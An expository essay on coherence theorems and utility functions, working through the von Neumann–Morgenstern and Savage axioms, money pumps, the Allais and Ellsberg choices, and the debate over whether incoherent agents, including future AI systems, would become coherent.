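# Coherence theorems, utility functions, and whether an agent can start out incoherent

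## What coherence means and two ways to read the demand for it

In decision theory, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences, where an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An agent is coherent if a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, fits all its preferences, so that it always favours the option with the highest average utility. Several theorems, which writers on artificial intelligence often call coherence theorems, establish what preferences must be like for such a function to exist. They don't explain how an agent comes to have such preferences, and it is an open question whether an agent can start without them and acquire them later.

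### One traveller, three cities

Suppose a traveller is choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). She likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking is her preference relation, a record of which options she puts above, below or level with others. Any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent it, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. For a finite list of options, such numbers exist exactly when she ranks every pair, even if she ranks them level, and when liking one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, always means she likes the first at least as much as the third.

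Numbers of this sort carry the order and nothing more. To find out how far above Amsterdam she places Bangkok, one has to bring in risk. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, for instance a voucher that yields Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. Raise *p* from zero until she finds the voucher exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok, and suppose this happens at three quarters. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The voucher is then worth

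1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and so is Bangkok. The sum is the voucher's expected utility: the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

Bangkok's utility of 3/4 constrains her later choices. If she is offered a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, she turns it down, because the toss has an expected utility of only 1/2. A second traveller with the same ranking, who thinks Bangkok only as good as a one-in-four chance of Cardiff, would take the toss. If the first traveller took it too, no utility function would fit her, because she would be treating a half chance of Cardiff, her favourite city, as better than a three-quarters chance.

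A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting stated axioms can always be represented by a utility function, and in some versions by a probability function too. Utility here measures preference, not pleasure, and one traveller's utility of 3/4 cannot be meaningfully compared with another's.

Arguments that an agent should be coherent, or will be, also rely on the term "dominated strategy". The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, defines it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) as a strategy that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She pays 20 euros to exchange it for Bangkok, 20 more to exchange Bangkok for Cardiff, and 20 more to change Cardiff back to Amsterdam. The first two exchanges fit her ranking, but the last does not. Her strategy is dominated because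 if she had kept her original ticket, she would be going to the same city with 60 euros more.

Beliefs can also be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. In exchange for one apple, you offer her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. She accepts, because by her probabilities the payout is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. But she loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

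### Four ways to lack a utility function

"Incoherent" covers several conditions that have little in common except that the agent has no utility function. One is conflict between preferences, as when the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. A utility function would have to give Cardiff a number both higher and lower than Amsterdam's. This preference cycle can lead her to make all three of the paid exchanges above.

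An agent may also have no preference between two options without thinking them equally good. Suppose she has no preference between a trip to Bangkok and a trip to Cardiff, and still has none when the price of the Cardiff trip drops by 20 euros. If she had thought the trips exactly equal, the discount would have made her prefer Cardiff. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap, and often represent it with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A gap need not contradict anything, since she could fill it in later and keep every preference she already has, whereas she can remove a cycle only by giving up one of the preferences in it.

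Random choices are harder to diagnose. On ten Mondays she gets the same offer, and she picks Bangkok seven times and Cardiff three, which economists call stochastic choice. She may be indifferent, in which case a single utility function still fits her and assigns both cities the same number. But as EJT points out, she may instead have a gap, since an agent with a gap also has to choose something and may choose arbitrarily. A small bonus helps to tell the cases apart. If adding 20 euros to Cardiff makes her pick it every time, she was indifferent, and if the split hardly changes, she was not.

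Finally, preferences may change. In January she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and in June Bangkok to Cardiff, having learned nothing new about either. A utility function fits her preferences in each month, but no single function fits both. If she had read in May that Cardiff's hotels were closing, the switch would not be a failure, because her estimate of the outcomes would have changed rather than her ranking of them. The standard literary case is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. He knows that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, and he reaches Ithaca with some humiliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the wise choice given what he foresees, though he ranks the outcome below one he could have had if his preferences were steadier.

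Any of the four kinds of incoherence could explain the traveller's loss of 60 euros. She may have cyclic preferences, lack a ranking of the cities even when switching carries a 20-euro fee, choose at random, or change her preferences between exchanges. An observer can't tell which from the loss alone. A test for one kind of incoherence also doesn't detect the others. For example, counting cycles will miss a gap in her ranking, and asking each question only once will miss randomness.

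### Constraint and outcome

The theorems are older than the dispute over how agents come to satisfy them. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that suitable axioms on preference could yield both probabilities and utilities, but he did not give a full proof. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced their version, for lotteries with known probabilities, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the axiomatic proof in the 1947 edition. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived the probabilities from preferences as well. The idea entered writing about AI from about 2007, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work. He presented the expected utility theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities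 rather than from given axioms". EJT disputes the derivation, chiefly because it overlooks the possibility of gaps. Whether or not it succeeds, Omohundro used the theorem in a new way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had asked what follows if preferences obey the axioms, while he offered a reason why a machine's preferences would come to obey them.

The demand for coherence can be read in two ways, which give different answers about an agent that does not meet it. The first treats it as a constraint, so that whatever breaks the axioms is irrational or, in a stronger version, not an agent at all. The milder version usually rests on the harm that incoherence does to the agent, and in particular on money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off by its own preferences. The stronger version needs a claim about what preferring is. The philosopher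 John Broome comes close to making one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that it is part of the meaning of "better" that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If to prefer something is to judge it better, then when a traveller reports a cycle of three preferences, either "Cardiff" is not quite the same option in each comparison or she does not understand what she is saying. If we extend this reasoning to a creature whose choices form no order anywhere, we may well doubt that it has preferences. Broome's own argument, however, concerns a single axiom and does not go that far.

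The stronger version is too strict, because if full coherence were the condition for being an agent, no human being would be one. Elliott observes in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that the standard theorems seem suited only to highly idealised subjects, whose degrees of belief are infinitely precise and always obey the probability laws. Even Yudkowsky, who thinks the theorems point to the right standard, grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

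If coherence is read as an outcome, a system may lack it at first and acquire it through learning, selection or reflection. The question is then whether the traveller changes after losing her 60 euros. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists roughly what would have to hold for the loss to change her. She must be able to notice the pattern, which appears only when her three choices are considered together. The loss must be large enough to be worth her attention. It must lead her to revise her preferences, though she could equally conclude that 60 euros was a fair price for three improvements. And she must be able to change what she prefers. Something outside the agent may make the change instead, such as a developer who adjusts a program that wastes money. Grace doubts that coherence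 then adds much to the developer's wish for the program to do what he wants.

Grace calls the resulting incentive a coherence pressure and adds that, for all anyone knows, it may often be too weak to matter. So on the outcome reading, an incoherent agent need not end up coherent. It may stay in its cycle because the trades that would exploit it never arise, or it may become more coherent in one area of choice and not in another. This makes the reading harder to refute than Omohundro's claim of convergence, but it also predicts very little unless we know how strong the pressure is.

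A person can accept both the milder constraint and the outcome reading by thinking that the traveller is irrational today but will probably be less so next year. Only the stronger constraint rules out the outcome reading. Learning and reflection need something to work on that can already make choices, lose by them and respond to the loss before the process is finished, so anyone who denies that this thing is an agent needs another term for it.

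### Norm, description and prediction

Writers on coherence make three different claims in similar words: that agents ought to maximise expected utility, that one can describe their behaviour as if they did, and that sufficiently capable systems will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates theories of how people should decide from theories of how they do decide and from theories that only predict their choices correctly. Economists have had some reason to blur these distinctions. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that many of their generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how it would be rational to choose, whereas chemists' generalisations about molecules don't also say how molecules ought to behave.

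Different evidence bears on the norm and the prediction. People who violate expected utility theory don't refute it as a norm, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. An argument that some violation is reasonable would count against the norm, for example an argument that a person need not rank a career in law against one in music. The prediction is false if capable systems turn out to have stable cycles or gaps in their preferences, however good the arguments that they shouldn't.

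As a description of an agent, expected utility fits too easily. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who accepts every proposal that saves a life for under $500,000 and rejects every one that costs over $600,000 per life, and who sees no proposals in between. His record fits a price of $510,000 per life as well as it fits $590,000, and he may never have thought of a number. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot establish what beliefs and utilities are, or that we ought to maximise expected utility. An agent that fits one utility function also fits other descriptions, including some in which its beliefs are incoherent and it does not maximise anything.

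Even the traveller's cycle can be made coherent if one is free enough in naming the outcomes. If "Cardiff when the alternative was Bangkok" and "Cardiff when the alternative was Amsterdam" count as different holidays, the contradiction disappears. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. Some decision theorists accept this and treat expected utility as a way to organise what we know about an agent's desires, rather than as a test an agent can pass or fail. But a description that fits any behaviour cannot support a prediction. To predict anything about future machines, one has to fix in advance what counts as an outcome (money, cities, lives saved) and claim that a single utility function over those outcomes will fit their behaviour.

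The prediction follows from the norm only with a further premise. EJT notes that philosophers outside AI safety use money-pump arguments to conclude that rationality requires an axiom, while writers in AI safety conclude that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Someone who draws the second conclusion from the first must add that capable systems will do what rationality requires, which is a claim about training and design. Bales states the resulting argument in its usual form in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. On this argument, we should expect artificial general intelligence (systems able to carry out cognitive tasks at a high level) to behave as if maximising expected utility.

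Yudkowsky also offers a more guarded version, in which a powerful machine may go in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute. But if human observers cannot see the circles, the machine will look coherent to them, and they may as well treat it as coherent. This is partly a prediction about the observers, because people too slow to catch the machine's mistakes would report coherence whether or not it was there.

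## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: an agent that is told the odds

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem covers the simplest kind of risky choice, in which the agent knows the probability of every outcome, as a roulette player does. But a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't know the chance of a storm that day, because even good weather statistics for the region don't settle it. She has to supply her own probabilities, and Leonard Savage's theorem covers agents like her.

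Suppose a woman enters a raffle whose prizes are a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle. Every ticket shows its odds, such as a 20% chance of the car, a 30% chance of the motorcycle and a 50% chance of the bicycle. A ticket may also have other tickets as prizes, and the theorem treats such a ticket as identical to the plain one with the same overall odds. The theorem starts with her ranking of all possible tickets and derives the utilities of the prizes from it. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, a page on the history of economic thought, says von Neumann and Morgenstern's great insight was to start with preferences over lotteries and deduce preferences over outcomes from them.

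### The four axioms

X ≽ Y means that she likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, she strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, she is indifferent, written X ~ Y. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. A guaranteed prize counts as a lottery that yields that prize with probability 1.

Completeness means that she can rank any two lotteries, even if she ranks them level:

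for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.

A preferential gap violates the completeness axiom. An agent satisfies the axiom automatically if a preference is only a disposition to choose, because she will pick something. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have made one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires her to.

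Transitivity excludes preference cycles:

if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Independence concerns mixtures. If she prefers X to Y, she must still prefer it after someone dilutes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion:

if X ≻ Y and 0 < *p* < 1, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.

Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a coin that decides whether you choose between X and Y or play an unrelated game. He argues that the possibility of playing the other game is no reason to change your preference between X and Y.

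Continuity means that every intermediate option has a tipping point:

if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some *p* between 0 and 1, *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ~ Y.

The continuity axiom excludes outcomes so bad that even a tiny chance of them is never worth taking. Many people feel that way about death and think they would never risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Someone who compared lotteries by the chance of dying, and looked at money only to break ties, would satisfy the other three axioms but have no utility function of the required kind.

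The theorem states that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Here EU(X) is the expected utility of X. Nobody disputes the mathematics. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises the proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, to verify that the utility function exists and is unique in the sense explained below.

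The direction from utility to axioms is easy to prove. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, which gives completeness, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Mixing X and Y with the same Z adds the same amount to both averages, so the larger stays larger, which gives independence. If Y ranks between X and Z, then as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the average for a mixture of X and Z moves continuously from Z's value to X's and equals Y's at some point, which gives continuity. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare start with this direction, covering what preferences must be like for expected utility to represent them. A single violation of any axiom shows that expected utility cannot represent an agent's preferences, whatever the utility function.

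### How to build the utility function

The other direction, from axioms to utility, uses the recipe that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Suppose she likes the car best and the bicycle least, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. Continuity guarantees that there is some probability at which she is indifferent between getting the motorcycle for sure and a gamble that gives her the car with that probability and the bicycle otherwise. If that probability is 70%, the motorcycle gets a utility of 0.7.

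Now offer her two tickets she has never considered. One gives a half chance of the motorcycle, the other a 40% chance of the car, and both pay the bicycle otherwise. Their expected utilities are

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40,

so she must prefer the chance of the car.

Independence explains why she should multiply and add. She finds the motorcycle exactly as good as a 70% chance of the car, and independence, together with the other axioms, lets us swap one for the other inside any lottery without making it better or worse. After the swap, the first ticket gives a half chance of a 70% chance of the car, or 35%. Both tickets now have only cars and bicycles as prizes, so we can picture each as a drum of a hundred balls. The second drum has 40 balls marked with a car, and the first has 35. We can pair the balls so that 95 pairs have matching prizes, and in the other five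 the second drum has a car where the first has a bicycle. She prefers cars to bicycles, so by independence again she prefers the second drum.

The same procedure works for any number of prizes. We replace each prize with the chance of the car that she finds equally good, then calculate the total chance of winning the car. Because the car is the best prize, that total is the lottery's expected utility on this scale. The averaging comes from the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, so we don't have to assume that she does sums in her head.

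Without independence, the swap can fail. She might think a guaranteed motorcycle is as good as a 70% chance of the car, yet think a 50% chance of the motorcycle is much worse than a 35% chance of the car. Then 0.7 would describe how she ranks a guaranteed motorcycle, but not how she ranks tickets that might not pay one. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, credits this axiom with "enormous structural work" and describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial. Completeness is more controversial than that suggests, but the essay is right that the averaging comes from independence.

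Her utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If *u* fits her preferences, the only other functions that fit are those of the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. This is why the utilities of the traveller's cities could run from 1 to 5 as well as from 0 to 1. Squaring the raffle utilities, which gives 0, 0.49 and 1, keeps the order of the prizes but implies different choices between gambles. With a utility of 0.7 for the motorcycle, she prefers a half chance of it to a 30% chance of the car, since 0.35 is more than 0.30. With 0.49, she would prefer the chance of the car, since the half chance of the motorcycle would be worth only 0.245.

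### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to violate independence. The standard version uses prizes of one and five million dollars. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between 1A and 1B, then between 2A and 2B:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
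| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Gamble 1A gives one million for certain. Gamble 1B gives an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Gamble 2A gives an 11% chance of one million, and 2B gives a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A.

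No utility function fits both choices. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring 1A to 1B means

*u*(1) > 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Preferring 2B to 2A means

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) leaves

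0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1),

which is the reverse of what the first choice implied. The table shows why. The two pairs differ only in the last column, and within each pair the last column is the same whichever gamble you take. Cover it up and the two choices are identical.

Expected utility theory allows people to be cautious or bold. Set *u*(0) at 0 and *u*(5) at 1. A cautious person for whom a million is worth more than 10/11 chooses 1A and 2A, and a bolder one for whom it is worth less chooses 1B and 2B. But the theory does not allow for a person who prefers 1A in the first pair and 2B in the second. The same conflict can arise with smaller prizes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with $2,400 and $2,500.

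People who choose 1A and 2B can give a reason. If they end up with nothing in the first pair, they have given up a certain million, whereas in the second pair they would probably have won nothing anyway. One way to account for this is to treat "nothing, having turned down a certain million" as a separate and worse outcome. If that outcome has a utility of −0.2, ordinary nothing 0, one million 0.9 and five million 1, then 1A beats 1B by 0.9 to 0.899 and 2B beats 2A by 0.1 to 0.099, which removes the contradiction.

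Lecture notes from Ohio State University reproduce an example with the same structure by the economist Mark Machina. In it, you would rather watch a beautiful film about Venice than stay at home. By independence, you should also prefer a 99% chance of a trip to Venice and a 1% chance of the film to a 99% chance of the trip and a 1% chance of staying at home. But if you had just missed out on the trip, you might rather stay at home than watch the film.

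Redescribing the outcomes creates a problem, because the theorem needs her to rank every lottery over whatever outcomes we list. If "the film, having just missed Venice" is on the list, she has to rank a lottery that yields it for certain, even though that lottery gave her no chance of a trip to Venice. It is hard to know what preferring that lottery to another would mean.

Yudkowsky takes a harder line. He grants that a person may value the feeling of certainty and that the formalism leaves this out, but he doubts that a minute's comfort is a wise reason to give up a chance at millions. He thinks she should compare how much the first million would improve her life with how much four more would. With the standard figures, she should choose 1B and 2B if the extra four million would do more than a tenth as much good as the first, and 1A and 2A if it would do less. This is sensible advice for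 someone who already wants to be consistent, but it doesn't show that a person who keeps the original pair of choices has made a mistake. Whether she would ever lose anything by those choices depends on the trades people offer her.

### What the agent must already have

The theorem assumes much that real agents may lack, including a settled ranking of every lottery. With only three prizes there are infinitely many lotteries, one for each way of dividing up the probability, and the agent must rank them all, including the vast majority that no one will ever offer it. The prizes can also be strange, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a lottery with a 40% chance of a banana and a 60% chance of a coin toss between a million dollars and death. An agent that has learned to choose well among the options it has met may still have no ranking of this one.

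She must also take the probabilities as given. If she distrusts the odds printed on the ticket, or treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%, she is ranking different lotteries from the ones the theorem describes.

The theorem assumes that the agent can calculate odds without effort. It treats a half chance of a 70% chance of the car as the same object as a 35% chance of the car, so she cannot rank one above the other by failing to multiply. Two stages are easy to multiply, but with twenty most people would need paper, and an agent that tires, guesses or runs out of time would rank many equivalent tickets differently. The theorem also leaves out anyone who enjoys the suspense of a draw in several rounds and would pay more for it than for a shorter draw with the same final odds, because it treats the two draws as the same option.

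Finally, the axioms all concern preferences that she holds at a single moment. To find her 70%, an experimenter would have to ask her about many tickets in turn, perhaps over an afternoon, and assume that her ranking did not shift between questions. The theorem doesn't need that assumption because it involves no series of questions. Similarly, Yudkowsky's coin, which lands before you choose, is a story told to make independence plausible. The axiom itself concerns only how she ranks two mixtures, with no order of events.

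### Utility need not exist inside the agent

We obtained the numbers 0.40 and 0.35 from her preferences, so the fact that 0.40 is larger doesn't explain why she chose the 40% ticket. We chose 0.7 because she is indifferent between two options, and we used it to calculate what else she must prefer if she satisfies the axioms. Like Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, she may never have thought of a number.

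The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, divides many arguments for expected utility into three premises: that the axioms are the axioms of rational preference, that anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and that anyone who can be represented this way really has the beliefs and utilities in the representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes the second premise when the agent knows the odds. The other two are philosophical claims that need a separate defence.

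The difference matters once we think about how an agent might change. Suppose two machines always make the same choices among a large but finite set of raffle tickets. One stores the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 and calculates its choices from them. The other looks up its choices in a long table of which ticket beats which. The same utility function fits both, so the theorem puts them in the same class. But if the first machine's 0.7 is changed to 0.6, many of its choices shift together and it remains coherent. Reversing a single comparison in the second machine's table leaves every other entry unchanged and can create a cycle, so the second machine is much easier to make incoherent.

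### Sorting preferences without predicting them

The theorem separates the preference relations that some utility function fits from those that none fits. It can be used to check whether an agent's preferences are coherent, much as a carpenter can use Pythagoras's theorem and its converse to check whether a corner is square. Neither theorem has any bearing on whether the agent's preferences become more coherent, or the carpenter's corners squarer, with practice.

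Suppose someone chooses 1A and 2B on Monday, works through the algebra on Tuesday, and switches to 2A. Her preferences over the four gambles fail the test on Monday and pass it on Tuesday. They would also have passed if she had kept 2B and switched to 1B instead, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either repair. The theorem applies in the same way to someone who switches in the opposite direction, from 1A and 2A to 1A and 2B. In each case we can test the preferences before and after the change, but the change itself is a matter of psychology, or of programming if the agent is a machine.

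The test also doesn't measure how far an agent is from satisfying the axioms. Someone who violates independence once, in a choice between two gambles she will never face, fails the test just as completely as someone whose preferences have no pattern. To claim that an agent is becoming more coherent, we need a way to count or weigh its violations, and the axioms don't provide one.

So the theorem does not forbid an agent to begin with incoherent preferences, and it does not predict that the agent will lose them.

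## Savage's theorem: an agent that has to supply its own probabilities

Savage's theorem derives both a probability for the storm and a utility for each result from the mountaineer's preferences among the things she could do.

Savage described choices like hers in three terms. A state is one way the world might turn out, specified in every respect that matters to the decision. A consequence is anything that might happen to her, including everything she cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state:

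| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | frostbite | the summit |
| Stay | a day in the hut, glad to have missed the storm | a day in the hut, sorry to have missed the summit |

An event is a set of states, such as all those with a storm before noon. She has preferences between acts, and Savage laid down seven postulates for those preferences.

### The seven postulates

She must rank all acts completely and transitively, as von Neumann and Morgenstern required for lotteries. This is P1.

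P2 is the sure-thing principle. Suppose two ridges lead up the mountain:

| | Storm | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| North ridge | back to the hut | the summit | a lower peak |
| South ridge | back to the hut | a lower peak | the summit |

She prefers the north ridge. Then she hears that the hut is closing, so a storm would mean a night in the open on either ridge. The storm outcome is now much worse but still the same for both routes, so P2 requires her to still prefer the north ridge. In general, her preference between two acts must not depend on what they yield in the states where they agree. The Allais choices break this rule, because the gambles in each pair agree on tickets 12 to 100.

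People usually defend the principle by supposing that she first learns whether there will be a storm. She would prefer the north ridge if she knew there would be no storm, and would have no reason to prefer the south if she knew there would be one. So she shouldn't prefer the south ridge when she doesn't know. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, reports that Savage declined to make this version a postulate because it relies on undefined terms about knowledge and possibility. The postulate he adopted concerns her preferences between acts at a single moment and doesn't specify what she will prefer after learning something.

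P3 requires her ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. If she prefers the summit to the lower peak, she must prefer it in cloud as well as in sun. P4 separates her beliefs from the prizes. If she would rather bet on a storm than on sunshine for a prize of ten euros, she must make the same choice when the prize is a thousand. P5 requires only that she prefers at least one consequence to another.

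P6 plays the role that continuity plays when the odds are known. If she prefers one act to another, she must be able to divide the states into a finite number of events, each small enough that she would still prefer the first act if the consequence of either act in that event were changed to anything else, even something dreadful. This requires infinitely many states. P7 extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Roughly, if she prefers one act to every consequence that a second act might yield, she must like the first act at least as much as the second.

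### From bets to probabilities, and then to utilities

To find out which of two events an agent thinks more likely, we ask her which one she would rather bet on for the same prize. If she would rather win 100 euros for a storm than for sunshine, we infer that she thinks a storm more likely.

A single choice between bets may not reveal which event someone thinks is more likely. Ellsberg points out that someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome would be indifferent between any two such bets, without thinking the events equally likely or having any probabilities at all. The postulates rule out this way of choosing. P1 makes the ranking of events complete and transitive, and P4 keeps it the same for every prize. P2 implies that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the order, so someone who thinks a storm more likely than sunshine must also think "storm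 or cloud" more likely than "sunshine or cloud".

A ranking of events doesn't yet contain any numbers, but she can get them by imagining ten tosses of a coin. Suppose she thinks all 1,024 possible sequences are equally likely. She would rather bet on a storm than on any 307 of them, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on a storm. Her probability for a storm is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow the interval, and only one number lies inside all the intervals. P6 guarantees that the states can be divided finely enough for this to work, even without a coin.

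Once every event has a probability, every act amounts to a lottery. Climbing, for example, is a 30% chance of frostbite and a 70% chance of the summit. Savage proved that her ranking of these lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so we can find her utilities just as we did for the raffle prizes. If an act yields consequence *x*₁ in event *E*₁, *x*₂ in event *E*₂ and so on, its value is

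P(*E*₁) *u*(*x*₁) + P(*E*₂) *u*(*x*₂) + …

and she prefers whichever act has the higher value. The probability function P is unique, and so is *u*, apart from its scale and zero point.

Suppose frostbite has a utility of 0, the summit 1, and a day in the hut 0.8 if there is a storm and 0.6 if there isn't. If her probability for a storm is 0.3, climbing has an expected utility of 0.7 and staying has 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, so she climbs. If it were 0.35, climbing would have an expected utility of 0.65 and staying 0.67, so she would stay.

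### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which many people don't behave as if they had probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball. Would you rather bet on red or on black? Would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
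| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Very often, Ellsberg found, people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities of the three colours. Choosing red over black means

*r* > *b*,

and choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means

*b* + *y* > *r* + *y*,

which reduces to *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both. Adjusting the utilities doesn't help, because the only consequences are $100 and nothing, and everyone prefers $100. The choices also break the sure-thing principle directly, since the two bets in each pair agree on yellow.

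These people know that 30 of the 90 balls are red, so a bet on red has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a bet on black has a chance somewhere between zero and two thirds. A bet on "black or yellow" has a chance of exactly two thirds, while a bet on "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as one third. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance will choose red and then "black or yellow" every time. Her preferences are complete and transitive, so they contain no gaps or cycles, but she has no single probability for black.

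Ellsberg's evidence was mostly informal. He asked people what they would do in imaginary cases, though he also cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supports his findings. After he showed them the conflict, some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them, felt guilty and went back to think again. Savage himself broke the sure-thing principle when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg was "reluctant to try him again". A handful of colleagues is too few to show how common each response is, but enough to show that someone can understand the theorem, reflect on the conflict and still want to keep the choices that cause it.

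Evidence about the urn may do more than reflection to make people's choices coherent. In another version, people choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in an unknown ratio, and most prefer to bet on the known urn whatever the colour. After seeing two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but would still pay much less for it than for a bet on the known urn. As the sample grew, the range of reasonable estimates for the chance of red would narrow, and the conflict with Savage's postulates would matter less. An agent could therefore become more coherent by learning what is in the urn, without deciding to obey the postulates.

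### What a learner needs before it starts

The theorem requires a lot of an agent that has yet to learn about its surroundings. For one thing, the agent must rank every act that anyone can define, not just those it could perform. In the choice between two urns, there are four possible bets, one for each colour in each urn. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, count 16 acts under Savage's method, because a state has to specify the ball from both urns, which gives four states and 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign winning or losing to them. The extra twelve include a bet that wins if the two balls differ in colour, which the player could never check because they will only draw from one urn. With ten states and three consequences, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acts.

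Some of these acts are barely intelligible. Savage needs constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state, to compare consequences. So the mountaineer has to rank an act that leaves her in the hut, glad to have missed the storm, even in states with no storm. The Venice film example has the same problem. If we take the gladness out of the consequence, the constant act makes sense again, but then a day in the hut is worth more when there is a storm. Her choice of which event to bet on could then depend on whether the prize was a day in the hut or the summit, which would violate P4.

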